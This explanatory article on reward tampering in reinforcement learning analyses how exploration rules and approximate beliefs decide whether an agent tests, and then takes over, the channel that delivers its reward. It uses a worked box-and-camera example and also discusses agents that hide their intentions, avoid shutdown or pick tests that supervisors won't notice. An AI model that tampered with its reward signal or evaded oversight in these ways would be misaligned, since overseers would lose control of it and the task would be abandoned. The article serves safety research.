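# How Exploration Rules and Approximate Beliefs Affect Whether an Agent Tests Its Reward Channel

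## Two explanations of reward and three ways to explore

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and learns to maximize its total reward. Nobody tells the agent what caused a particular reward, so it has to infer the cause from its record of actions, observations and rewards. The cause it infers determines what it tries to bring about.

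Designers who want a useful result from an agent have to build something physical that turns the result into a number and sends that number to the agent, such as a sensor, a person typing ratings, or a program that reads a screen. Each reward therefore has two possible explanations, since it may have followed the result or the number that reported it. The two normally go together, but an agent that could make them differ would learn which one determines its reward. If the answer is the number, the agent gains a reason to take control of the sensor, the rater or the program. Researchers call taking control in this way reward tampering, or wireheading.

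In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish an agent that alters the program computing its reward from one that feeds the unaltered program false information about the world. They trace the second case to the "delusion box" that Ring and Orseau described in 2011. An agent's uncertainty about the cause of its rewards matters most in this case, because the agent may not know that false information would increase its reward until it has tried some.

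### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would test its reward channel and then act on what it found. Cohen and Hutter retold the argument for general readers in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how well the world is going. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the camera's reading as its reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained that the box is magic because it assumes away the problem that nobody can measure how good the world is. Anything that still goes wrong therefore can't be caused by a bad measure.

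Two hypotheses fit everything this agent has seen. The world-state hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and so depends on the state of the world that the designers care about. The signal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera reads, whatever the box shows. Cohen calls them "distal" and "proximal". Other signal hypotheses concern other points in the chain, such as the voltage in the wire behind the camera, but these two are enough to show the difficulty.

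Let *b* be the number on the box and *c* the number the camera reads. The world-state hypothesis predicts a reward of *b*, and the signal hypothesis predicts a reward of *c*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the new observation's probabilities under each. On an ordinary day *b* = *c*, so the observed reward has the same probability under both hypotheses and the ratio is 1. If the agent starts out thinking the world-state hypothesis is three times as likely as the signal hypothesis, those odds will be unchanged after a million ordinary rewards.

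If the agent slips a piece of paper with a "1" on it between the box and the camera while the box shows 0.6, the world-state hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the signal hypothesis predicts 1. The reward comes through the camera, so the agent receives 1, and the world-state hypothesis is false as it stands. The agent could add an exception for covered cameras, but the amended hypothesis would also predict a reward of 1 for showing the camera a 1, so it would lead to the same behaviour as the signal hypothesis.

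A reward-channel test is an action whose observed outcome differs under the two hypotheses. Using the paper with a 1 on it is a tampering test, meaning a reward-channel test that would also be the agent's most rewarding action if the signal hypothesis were true. Using a paper with 0.2 on it would separate the hypotheses just as well, but it is a neutral probe because it isn't a good way to earn reward under either hypothesis. Some agents may be willing to run one of these tests but not the other.

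Every number the agent receives comes through the camera, so no result counts against the signal hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that what satisfied its designers was "the sending of the reward itself; no observation can refute that".

### The argument and its assumptions

In this argument, an advanced agent thinks of both hypotheses, finds both plausible, sees that an experiment could decide between them with little sacrifice, and runs it. The experiment rules out the world-state hypothesis, so the agent works to make the camera read 1 for as long as possible. Cohen and Hutter argue in The Conversation that no amount of energy would be quite enough, since more could always go into guarding the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays or people. Bengio and colleagues restated the later steps in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), adding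 that an agent which expects to tamper one day has reason to avoid shutdown and to hide its intentions until then. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) extended the worry from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general. They also doubt that empirical tests of sufficiently capable agents would reveal such tendencies.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen restated and defended in an essay for a forecasting prize, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Assumption 1 is that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do. Some researchers object that trained systems do not pursue reward at all. Assumption 5 is that if no theoretical argument can rule out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent that can act in enough different ways. Assumption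 6 is that an advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any game it can win. Assumptions 2, 3 and 4 determine whether the agent tests its reward channel.

Assumption 2 is that an advanced agent will probably understand what it stands to gain and lose by learning, and plan rationally on that understanding. Cohen gave two cases in the Hear This Idea interview. In the first, the agent thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. Since no reward exceeds 1, even a perfect test that sacrificed no reward could gain it at most about five billionths of a point on average, so it should not test. In the second, the hypotheses are comparably plausible, the agent will be acting for a long time and the test sacrifices little reward, so it should test. Roughly, testing is worthwhile when *p* × *g* × *T* is larger than the reward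 lost by testing, where *p* is the probability of the hypothesis that would change the agent's behaviour, *g* is the extra reward per step from acting on it, and *T* is the number of steps left.

Cohen accepts that this assumption can fail, and has designed a "pessimistic" agent that violates it. Cohen also allows that some developers may violate it by accident when they keep an agent close to an imitation of human behaviour, which many already do for other reasons. The main defence of the assumption is that it is hard to act very competently in the world while choosing badly what to learn about. That seems right, but competence at choosing what to learn comes in degrees, and an agent could be good at it overall and still use a crude rule for this particular question.

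Assumption 3 requires that the agent's prior, the probabilities it holds before it has any data, not make the signal hypothesis so unlikely that the agent may as well ignore it. The agent does not have to favour that hypothesis. The assumption matters a great deal because ordinary data do not change the odds between the two hypotheses, so the agent still has its initial bias when it decides whether to test.

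Cohen concedes that a chess program probably wouldn't take the signal hypothesis seriously, because learning systems usually favour hypotheses with short descriptions. It takes few words to say that the world is a chessboard and winning is rewarded, whereas the signal hypothesis has to include the planet Earth, a computer simulating a chess game on it, and a memory cell that records the winner. But an agent doing paid work in the real world has to model computers, cameras and people anyway, so the signal hypothesis adds little to the description. Cohen also expects developers to start many agents from ready-made models of the world that already contain such things. Cohen's essay adds that an agent that dismissed this hypothesis without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable ones too, and would be less capable as a result. This argument is weaker than the one about description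 length, since designers might manage to instil a bias against one narrow family of hypotheses and no others.

One of the interviewers at Hear This Idea proposed a similar approach, in which designers put paper in front of the camera a few times during training and tell the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen answered that they would need a separate channel to tell it this, such as a button that marks a reward as void. The signal hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera reads while nobody is pressing the button", which fits all the data again. This version is slightly longer, while the world-state hypothesis stays the same length. Cohen left open whether designers could add enough measures of this kind to make the agent drop the signal hypothesis.

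Assumption 4 is that an experiment to separate the hypotheses exists, and that its cost is small according to both of them. Both are needed because they can disagree about the cost. If the box reads 0.6 and the agent holds up the paper with 0.2 on it for one step, it loses 0.4 reward under the signal hypothesis but is only briefly distracted under the world-state hypothesis. Cohen defends the assumption by arguing that "the cost" means the cost of the least costly experiment available, so anyone who says it is high is claiming that a very capable agent could find no less costly experiment, and should have to argue for that in each setting.

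In some settings, an agent has little reason to test its reward channel. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards gives up a large share of them by spending one step on a test, and an agent that has stopped learning cannot use the result. Human supervision also makes testing riskier. Cohen says in the interview that people would switch off an agent that did something visibly bad before it could resist, and that applies to a conspicuous test as much as to full-scale tampering. If the agent put a piece of paper over the camera in a supervised room, it might lose every later reward under either hypothesis. The assumption that testing is worthwhile then depends on the agent finding a test that nobody notices or minds.

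To quantify these doubts, Cohen's essay considers a world where at least ten groups run extremely advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions. For each assumption, Cohen gives a credence (a personal probability) that it fails for at least a certain share of those agents.

| Assumption | Lowest share considered | Middle share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: rational weighing of learning | 40% that it fails for at least 40% of agents | 10% for at least 80% | 5% for at least 90% |
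| 3: no large bias against the signal hypothesis | 25% for at least 35% | 10% for at least 75% | 3% for at least 90% |
| 4: cheap experiments | 30% for at least 30% | 10% for at least 70% | 3% for at least 90% |

Cohen calls all the credences in the essay "optimistically biased" and warns readers not to assume that the true ones are close to them. Optimistic means leaning towards human survival, and therefore towards the assumptions failing, so the figures are best read as the most that Cohen would grant an opponent. They are also one person's judgement, not experimental results. Even so, a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for two agents in five is a sizeable concession, and the largest of the three.

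### Rules for exploring

Assumption 2 describes an ideal but does not specify how a real agent would approach it. The ideal starts from the posterior, which is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to its hypotheses after seeing its data. To compute it, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one.

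Given a posterior, a fully rational agent would use Bayes-optimal planning, which chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what the agent will learn along the way. This is the only rule described here that weighs the reward lost by testing against everything the agent could later do with the answer, but it can rarely be carried out. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) notes that a known theorem gives the optimal policy for a gambler facing a row of unrelated slot machines, but that computing one for more complicated problems is usually infeasible. The planner would have to consider every sequence of actions, every possible result, and every revised belief that would follow.

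Practical agents therefore use rules that need less computation. *ReversedQ* (2026), a paper on faster learning, sorts the main approaches into two groups, those that add a bonus for optimism and those that sample from a posterior. Objectives that reward information for its own sake form a third group.

Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. It is named after the pathologist William Thompson, who in 1933 asked how to divide patients between two untested treatments so as to cure the most. Russo and colleagues illustrate it with three slot machines. The agent has played the first two a thousand times each and is confident that they pay out 60% and 40% of the time. It has played the third only a few times and expects about 40%, with wide uncertainty. Thompson sampling picks the machines with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which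 match the agent's probabilities that each machine is the best of the three. An agent using this rule would cover the camera about as often as it drew the signal hypothesis.

Thompson sampling differs from what assumption 2 describes because it ignores how much time the agent has left. Russo and colleagues give the example of a gambler with a few minutes to fill before friends arrive, who would do better to stick with a decent slot machine than to keep exploring. Similarly, a Thompson sampler that considered the two hypotheses equally likely and had five steps left would still act on the signal hypothesis half the time, whether or not learning which one was true would be useful in those five steps.

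In longer tasks, it also matters how often the agent draws a new model of the world. In the usual procedure, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent draws one complete model, works out the best policy for it, follows that policy for a whole episode, then updates its beliefs. Russo and colleagues consider an agent that draws a new model at every step. It starts in the middle of a long corridor with a reward at one end, but doesn't know which end. The agent keeps changing direction, and its chance of walking straight to either end shrinks exponentially with the length of the corridor. The same problem would disrupt a reward-channel test that takes several steps, such as finding paper, writing a number and walking to the camera.

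Under optimism, the agent instead acts on whichever still-plausible hypothesis predicts the most reward. In a common version, which Murphy gives, the agent scores each action by its estimated reward plus a constant times the uncertainty in that estimate, then picks the action with the highest score. With the three slot machines and a constant of 2, the familiar 60% machine scores about 0.63 and the barely tried one about 0.70, so the agent picks the barely tried one. With a constant of 1, it picks the familiar one. The constant determines which hypotheses count as plausible, so for an agent with a camera it would determine whether the agent considers the signal hypothesis, which predicts an immediate reward of 1.

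An agent with an information-gain objective chooses the action whose outcome it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, a decisive test is expected to provide one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, while an ordinary action that leaves the camera uncovered provides none. At odds of nine to one, the same test is expected to provide about 0.47 bits. Murphy distinguishes this objective from the simpler idea of rewarding surprise, which can trap an agent in front of a television showing static that always surprises it but teaches it nothing. Designers rarely want an agent to seek information regardless of the reward lost, so they usually add the information gain to the ordinary reward or trade it off against reward. Information-directed sampling does the latter by choosing actions to minimise the square of the expected regret (the reward lost compared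 with always taking the best action) divided by the information gained about which action is best.

The rules differ on neutral probes. Russo and colleagues describe a problem with many actions, exactly one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0, plus an extra action whose reward is never more than 0.5 but reveals which action gives 1. It is sensible to take the revealing action once. Thompson sampling never takes it, because no hypothesis makes it the best choice, and instead rules out the other actions one at a time. Likewise, no hypothesis makes showing the paper with 0.2 on it the best choice. Thompson sampling and optimism, as defined here, can lead an agent to run a tampering test, but only a rule that values information gives it a reason to run the neutral probe.

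### Standing in for the posterior

All of these rules require a posterior, but outside textbook problems agents seldom have an exact one. The rescaling step requires a sum over every hypothesis the agent considers, and when each hypothesis is a setting of all the weights in a neural network, there are far too many to add up. A few combinations of prior and data, such as those in the slot machine example, have simple formulas for the posterior. For the rest, designers use an approximate posterior, a distribution that is easier to compute.

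The crudest substitute is a single best guess, where the agent fits one model to its data and acts on it without tracking what else might be true. Russo and colleagues simulated such an agent on three machines that pay out 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. It sometimes settled permanently on the worst machine, because two early wins there raised its estimate above the 50% it assumed for machines it had never played. An agent whose best guess is the world-state hypothesis would have no reason to test its reward channel, even if that hypothesis were only slightly more likely than the other.

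A variational fit keeps some uncertainty. The designer picks a simple family of distributions, often bell curves, and adjusts a member of it until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, whose value depends on the direction of comparison. The usual direction, which Murphy notes is much easier to compute, heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only modestly penalises leaving out possibilities that are likely under the posterior. The closely related Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the posterior's highest peak.

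An ensemble is a collection of separately trained models, each with its own random starting point and randomly altered copy of the data. To imitate Thompson sampling, the agent picks one member at random and acts on it. In one simulation by Russo and colleagues, with a small neural network and a hundred actions, thirty members were enough for very good results. Smaller ensembles behaved more like a single best guess and tended to settle too early. A smaller ensemble is also more likely to miss an unlikely hypothesis entirely. If the signal hypothesis has a posterior probability of 5% and each of ten members is an independent draw, there is a 60% chance that no member represents it.

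Markov chain Monte Carlo samples hypotheses by a random walk. It starts from an arbitrary hypothesis and moves step by step, under rules which ensure that in the long run it spends time at each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. Gibbs sampling changes one number in the hypothesis at a time. Langevin methods drift towards better-fitting hypotheses while adding random noise. A walk that stops early loses the long-run guarantee and may never have crossed from one good explanation to another. Murphy describes an even rougher experiment that used prompted language models to do the sampling, planning and updating. It worked surprisingly well on a toy problem with three states but failed on one with four.

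Russo and colleagues compared several approximations with exact Thompson sampling on problems simple enough to allow it and found broadly similar regret, which is somewhat reassuring about ordinary performance. But the posteriors in those problems have a single peak, the shape for which a Laplace approximation works best. The agent with the camera has two explanations that ordinary data can never distinguish. If its approximation keeps only one, the agent will earn exactly the same rewards as if it kept both, until somebody covers the lens.

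## A worked example with exact beliefs

An agent with only two hypotheses and three actions can compute its posterior exactly, and readers can check by hand what it would do under each exploration rule. The following calculation uses invented numbers and comes from no published source.

Suppose the agent assigns probability *w* = 0.05 to the signal hypothesis and the remaining 0.95 to the world-state hypothesis. In each round it chooses one of three actions, and it knows how much reward each action would yield under either hypothesis.

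| Action | Pay under the signal hypothesis | Pay under the world-state hypothesis | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.6 | 0.6 | nothing |
| Tampering test | 1 | 0.2 | which hypothesis is true |
| Neutral probe | 0.55 | 0.55 | which hypothesis is true |

Working keeps the number on the box at 0.6 and leaves the camera alone. For the tampering test, the agent stops working to hold a card showing 1 in front of the camera, and the number on the box falls to 0.2. The neutral probe takes less time, so the number falls only to 0.55. During the probe, the agent shows the camera 0.50 for the first half of the round and 0.60 for the second. The average reward is 0.55 whether the reward depends on the box or the camera, but a steady reward would indicate the box and a change halfway through would indicate the camera.

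The value of *w* describes what the agent expects, not what will happen. Either test will in fact favour the signal hypothesis, and the agent will then cover the camera in every later round, so the neutral probe is milder than the tampering test for only one round. The designers' concern is whether and when the agent runs either test.

### Rules that look one round ahead

In each round, a Thompson sampler draws the signal hypothesis, and so tampers, with probability 0.05. Otherwise it works, and it never runs the neutral probe. The agent learns nothing from working, so the probability stays at 0.05 until it first tampers, which takes 1/0.05 = 20 rounds on average. The chance that it tampers is 64% within 20 rounds and 99.4% within 100. An observer who saw ten rounds of ordinary work would learn little, since the agent gets through ten rounds without tampering 60% of the time.

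An optimistic agent tampers in the first round if 0.05 is enough for the signal hypothesis to count as plausible. Otherwise it works forever, because working never changes *w*. In the version that scores an action by its average reward plus a constant times its uncertainty, the tampering test has an average of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.174. It scores 0.589 with a constant of 2, which is lower than working, and 0.606 with a constant of 2.1, which is higher. A designer who adjusted the constant to speed up ordinary learning could cross that threshold without noticing. The probe's reward is certain, so its score is 0.55 whatever the constant.

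Researchers have found the same blind spot in settings unrelated to tampering. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that must give up some reward each time they observe their reward. Neither optimism nor Thompson sampling can determine when to observe, because observing is always worse than taking the same action without observing. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin at the far end, and a button that makes the coins' rewards visible but carries a penalty. An optimistic agent never pushes the button. It keeps taking the nearer coin, and since it can't see the reward, it never corrects its high estimate. In the camera example, the agent needs no button to test tampering. Taking the action that it hopes will give a reward of 1 also shows whether it does, so a rule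 that would never find the large coin can still find tampering.

The agent values the tests differently when its objective rewards information. Its uncertainty about the two hypotheses is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.286 bits, and either test removes all of it. An agent that wants only information is therefore indifferent between them, even though the probe yields a reward of 0.55 and tampering an expected reward of 0.24. If the designer instead adds a bonus for each bit to the ordinary reward, the agent prefers the probe to working once the bonus exceeds 0.05/0.286, or about 0.175. If no probe is available, the agent tampers only if the bonus exceeds about 1.26.

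Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy (2017) set out in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, sets its own rate of exploration. An agent that already knew the truth would average 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62 per round. Compared with that, the expected regret is 0.02 for working, 0.07 for the probe and 0.38 for tampering. If the agent probes with probability *q* and otherwise works, the ratio it minimises is

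(0.02 + 0.05*q*)² / (0.286*q*).

The minimum is at *q* = 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, so the agent probes after two and a half rounds on average. Tampering gives the same information for more regret, so its probability in the mixture is zero. If the probe is unavailable, 0.36 replaces 0.05 in the formula and the agent tampers with probability 0.02/0.36, or about 0.056. That is close to Thompson sampling's 0.05, but only because the agent would gain 0.4 by tampering if the signal hypothesis were true and lose 0.4 if it were false. With other payoffs, the two rules could differ widely.

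A less reliable probe can change which test the agent prefers. Suppose the probe gives the right answer only three times in four, while the tampering test remains decisive. The probe now yields 0.037 bits. Mixing the probe with work gives a ratio of 0.107 at best, compared with 0.101 for mixing tampering with work, so information-directed sampling drops the probe and tampers with probability 0.056. An agent with a bonus for information also skips the probe, working if the bonus is below about 1.26 per bit and tampering if it is above. Neutral probes keep these agents from tampering as a first step only when the probes provide enough information relative to the reward lost by using them.

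Rules that value an observation only if it would change the agent's next choice also fail when the probe is unreliable. One result in favour of the signal hypothesis would raise *w* from 0.05 to 0.136, but tampering is a better bet than working only when *w* is above 0.5, which would take three such results in a row. Such a rule would therefore value the first probe at zero, and the agent would never start probing. Russo and Van Roy found this flaw in the "knowledge gradient" rule, which in one of their examples picks the same inferior action for ever.

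### Planning over a fixed number of rounds

A Bayes-optimal planner compares whole plans. Over *n* rounds, working every time earns 0.6*n*. If the agent tampers first, it expects 0.24 in that round and 0.62 in each of the remaining *n* − 1 rounds, when it will know which action is best. The tampering test pays when

0.24 + 0.62(*n* − 1) > 0.6*n*,

which holds when *n* is greater than 19. The general formula is easier to see by taking the hypotheses separately. If the signal hypothesis is true, an agent that tampers first gains 0.4 in all *n* rounds, and if it is false, the agent loses 0.4 once. Testing therefore pays when 0.4*wn* exceeds 0.4(1 − *w*), or when *n* exceeds (1 − *w*)/*w*.

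The probe replaces 0.24 with 0.55 in the inequality, so it is worth running when *n* is greater than 3.5, which means at least four rounds. Both tests lead to the same knowledge, but the probe's expected reward is 0.31 higher, so the planner chooses it whenever both are available. If *w* were above 0.4375, the planner would choose to cover the camera instead, because the expected reward of doing so would then be more than 0.55.

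Suppose the designers prevented only neutral probes. A planner with 4 to 19 rounds ahead of it would stop testing, while one with 20 or more would run the tampering test instead. Thompson samplers and optimistic agents would behave as before.

The planner tests in the first round or never. Krueger and colleagues explain that if the agent declines to give up reward for information now, it will face the same choice next round with the same beliefs and less time to use the answer. In the example, each round of delay loses an expected gain of 0.02. So a planner that works in round one will probably keep working unless its beliefs change or it finds a test that requires giving up less reward, whereas a Thompson sampler may tamper at any time.

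Exact planning is easy here only because one test resolves the agent's uncertainty. Krueger and colleagues suggest an approximation that takes less computation. The agent estimates how many observations it would take to change its mind, and makes them if the reward it would give up is less than some multiple of the regret expected from committing now. Here, the single probe needed gives up 0.05, and committing to work has an expected regret of 0.02*n* over *n* rounds. With the multiple set to 1, the agent would probe when there are at least three rounds, which is close to the exact planner's threshold of four.

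### Short horizons

Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or caring only about the near future, as one way to keep an agent from tampering. With three rounds left, the planner runs neither test, so myopia works in its case. But Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling ignore the time remaining, so a Thompson sampler still has a 14% chance of tampering in those three rounds, and information-directed sampling has a 78% chance of running the probe.

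A short horizon can also restrain a Thompson sampler if tampering takes time to set up. Suppose the agent needs five rounds, earning nothing, to build a device that covers the camera. Even if the agent were certain of the signal hypothesis, it would earn *n* − 5 by building the device and 0.6*n* by working, so it would build the device only with at least 13 rounds left. With fewer rounds left, working is the best action under both hypotheses, so a Thompson sampler has no reason to tamper whichever one it draws. A short horizon is therefore a stronger safeguard against tampering that takes many rounds to set up than against quick tampering, such as putting a card in front of the lens.

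Many agents have no fixed last round. They instead discount the future, multiplying a reward *k* rounds away by γ to the power *k*, where γ is below 1. A Bayes-optimal agent of this kind runs the probe when γ is above 0.714. If only the tampering test is available, it runs that test when γ is above 0.947. Designers who want agents to plan ahead often choose values of 0.99 or more, which are above both thresholds.

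A longer horizon may not favour the test if the test could get the agent switched off. Suppose there is a probability *d* that people notice the test and end the agent's run, so that it gets no further reward. The plan is worth 0.55 + (1 − *d*) × 0.62(*n* − 1), and the agent's possible loss grows with *n* just as its possible gain does. If *d* is above about 3.2%, the test isn't worth running at any horizon. This assumes that the test is the only risky step. If later tampering could also get the agent switched off, the threshold would be lower.

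### Smaller probabilities

Lowering *w* makes the agent test later or less readily under every rule, but the size of the effect depends on the rule. The table's horizon for the tampering test assumes that no probe is available.

| | *w* = 0.05 | *w* = 0.01 | *w* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a Thompson sampler to tamper, in rounds | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Shortest horizon at which a planner tampers, in rounds | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
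| Shortest horizon at which a planner probes, in rounds | 4 | 14 | 127 |
| Chance per round that information-directed sampling probes | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Information from a decisive test, in bits | 0.286 | 0.081 | 0.011 |
| Bonus per bit at which the probe beats working | 0.175 | 0.62 | 4.4 |

The planner's expected gain from testing is 0.4*w* for each later round, so when *w* falls from 0.05 to 0.001, the gain falls by a factor of 50, but the information in the test falls only by a factor of 25. A fixed bonus for information therefore encourages an agent to examine unlikely hypotheses more than their effect on reward justifies. For example, at *w* = 0.001 and a bonus of 5 per bit, the agent runs the test even with one round left, when it can't use the answer.

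With optimism, by contrast, the same hypothesis at 0.001 either falls below the threshold and has no effect, or stays above it and makes the agent tamper at once. Making the signal hypothesis unlikely therefore delays tampering for a long time with Thompson sampling, but may not delay it at all with optimism. The next sections cover what happens when the agent's own value for *w* is wrong.

### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

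Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected result across those models. They adapted the design from an earlier optimistic agent by replacing the best case with the worst.

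If β is below 0.95, the agent keeps only the world-state hypothesis, so it works. If β is 0.95 or more, it keeps both hypotheses. Working then earns at least 0.6*n*. Probing first and acting on the result earns 0.6*n* − 0.05 in the worst case, where the world-state hypothesis is true and the probe was unnecessary. Tampering first earns 0.6*n* − 0.4 in the worst case. These shortfalls don't shrink as *n* grows, so the agent runs no test at any horizon. Raising *w* doesn't change this until the signal hypothesis is likely enough to be the only one the agent keeps.

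This protection disappears if the agent can test without giving up any reward. If the probe yielded a reward of 0.6 under both hypotheses, the pessimistic agent would be indifferent between probing and working, and Cohen and Hutter let it break ties arbitrarily. An agent good at finding such tests would face many of these ties.

Pessimism also discourages useful exploration, so the agent can hand a round over to a mentor, such as a human. It draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posteriors and uses them to estimate the reward the mentor would get. It hands over if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random margin, for instance one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. In the camera example, with rewards averaged per round, a handover requires drawing the signal hypothesis and a mentor who covers the camera. The estimate is then 1, compared with the agent's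 worst-case value of 0.6, so the margin must be below 0.4, which happens a fifth of the time. If the agent assigns probability *v* to having a mentor who covers the camera, it therefore hands over in a fraction of about *v*/100 of rounds. The mentor may not behave as the drawn model predicts, and *v* falls each time the mentor leaves the camera uncovered.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) combine pessimism with a push to explore in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, which studies agents whose rewards are sometimes hidden. Their agent assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen. That alone would make it neglect rewards that are hard but possible to observe, so they add a second routine that makes it try to observe every reward it can. This improves performance in their setting, but a similar routine in an agent with a camera could lead it to run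 the tests that pessimism would have prevented.

### When no test exists

In the example, the hypotheses predict different rewards when the agent covers the camera. Two other hypotheses might predict the same observations for every action and differ only in what they treat as valuable. Under the first, the camera's reading itself matters, so a reading of 1 is worth 1 even if a card produced it. Under the second, the reading is only a report, and a reading of 1 from a covered camera is a false report about a world worth 0.2. Both predict a reading of 1 when the camera is covered, so covering it leaves *w* at 0.05, as does every other action. The expected information gain is always zero, so no exploration rule can determine which hypothesis is correct.

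Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show how easy it is to construct such a pair. They separate the true reward from the observed reward, which may be corrupt. Suppose the agent observes 0.6 when it works and 1 when it covers the camera. In one world, those are the true rewards. In a second world, the true rewards are 0.4 and 0, but corruption produces the same observations. Covering the camera is best in the first world and working is best in the second. Each action's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so whatever a plan gains in one world it loses in the other. The agent needs some outside assumption to choose between the two worlds. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that knows that certain states are free of corruption, such as those in the laboratory that built it.

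A test can be missing even if nobody falsifies anything. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of supervisors who are never available in the evening. The rewards for evening work still exist, but the agent never sees them, so it can't distinguish between worlds that differ only in those rewards.

The theory of partial monitoring studies agents that receive some feedback but do not see their losses directly. It includes a condition for whether an agent can learn which of two actions is better. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, call two actions globally observable if we can assign a number to each possible piece of feedback from each action so that, whatever the truth is, the numbers for the feedback all the actions would give add up to the difference in loss between the two. In the camera example, tampering earns 0.4 more than working under the signal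 hypothesis and 0.4 less under the world-state hypothesis. Assigning 0.4 to a changing reward during the probe, −0.4 to a steady one, and 0 to everything else satisfies the condition. If no action gives different feedback under the two hypotheses, the total is the same under both, so it can't equal 0.4 under one and −0.4 under the other.

The feedback can come from a third action that is never worth taking for its own sake. Lattimore and Szepesvári give the example of a spam filter that gets no feedback when it labels a message, but can learn whether the message was spam by answering "don't know" and accepting a loss. Without that option, they call the problem hopeless, meaning that in the worst case the agent's losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) uses the same condition and sets hopeless problems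 aside as uninteresting for algorithm design. They are still relevant to tampering, because an agent has to act even when it can't learn which action is best.

The rules then lead to different behaviour. A Bayes-optimal agent chooses to work, since 0.6 is more than 0.24, but would cover the camera in every round if *w* were above 0.5. A Thompson sampler covers the camera in 5% of rounds indefinitely. An optimistic agent that takes the signal hypothesis seriously covers it in every round, because no disappointing result can lower its estimate. Kazemipour and colleagues describe this behaviour in agents that keep trying to see unobservable rewards, so they make their agent pessimistic about rewards it never manages to see. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses chooses to work. The absence of a test therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave its reward channel alone.

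Whether a test exists depends on what the agent is built to want. Cohen and colleagues consider agents that maximise the reward they receive, and such an agent can check a prediction about that reward by covering the camera. An agent that treats reward as evidence about something else may have no such check, and its prior then determines what it believes. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* proposes a middle course, in which value depends only on things that make some observable difference. It proves that for any reward of this kind, some experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average. The experiment may sacrifice a lot of value. In one example, an agent makes paperclips inside a shuttered box, and opening the shutter to look at them ruins them.

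### Links further down the channel

The signal hypothesis in the example covers several hypotheses, one for each link from the camera through the wire to the memory cell that stores the number for the learning program. Suppose the agent divides its 0.05 among them, giving 0.03 to the camera's reading, 0.01 to the voltage in the wire and 0.01 to the contents of the memory cell. A card showing a 1 changes all three together, so all three hypotheses predict a reward of 1. After receiving that reward, the agent rules out the box hypothesis and rescales the other three to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their proportions stay the same, however many times the agent repeats the test with other cards.

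An intervention changes every later link in the channel but no earlier one. To separate the camera from the wire, the agent has to intervene between them, for instance by disconnecting the wire and supplying its own voltage. To separate the wire from the memory cell, it has to write to the cell directly. If it could write to the cell at the start, that one test would rule out every earlier link, which placing a card in front of the lens can't do.

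The agent now has 1.37 bits of uncertainty about which link matters, more than the 0.286 bits it had about box versus camera. Whether it investigates depends on its exploration rule. Information-directed sampling counts only information about which action is best. If holding up the card gives a reward of 1 under all three remaining hypotheses, the agent has no such information left to gain and stops. An agent that gets a bonus for reducing any uncertainty may go on to test the wire and the cell. Russo and Van Roy show the same fault in an imagined shop. The shop could offer a customer every product, but it keeps withholding the favourites to find out how the customer ranks the rest.

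A planner would also stop, unless the card was unreliable. Suppose the card slips occasionally, so holding it up yields an average reward of 0.98, while writing to the memory cell would yield a steady 1 if the cell is what matters. If testing the cell reduces reward by 0.05 once, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 in each later round, and the test is worthwhile with 14 or more rounds ahead.

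## Proofs about exact beliefs

The worked example has two hypotheses and three actions, so its results might depend on the particular numbers. Mathematicians have proved more general versions of several of these results for agents that compute their posterior exactly. Most of the proofs come from general learning theory rather than work on reward tampering, so applying them to the camera takes further reasoning.

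### An informative action that is never best

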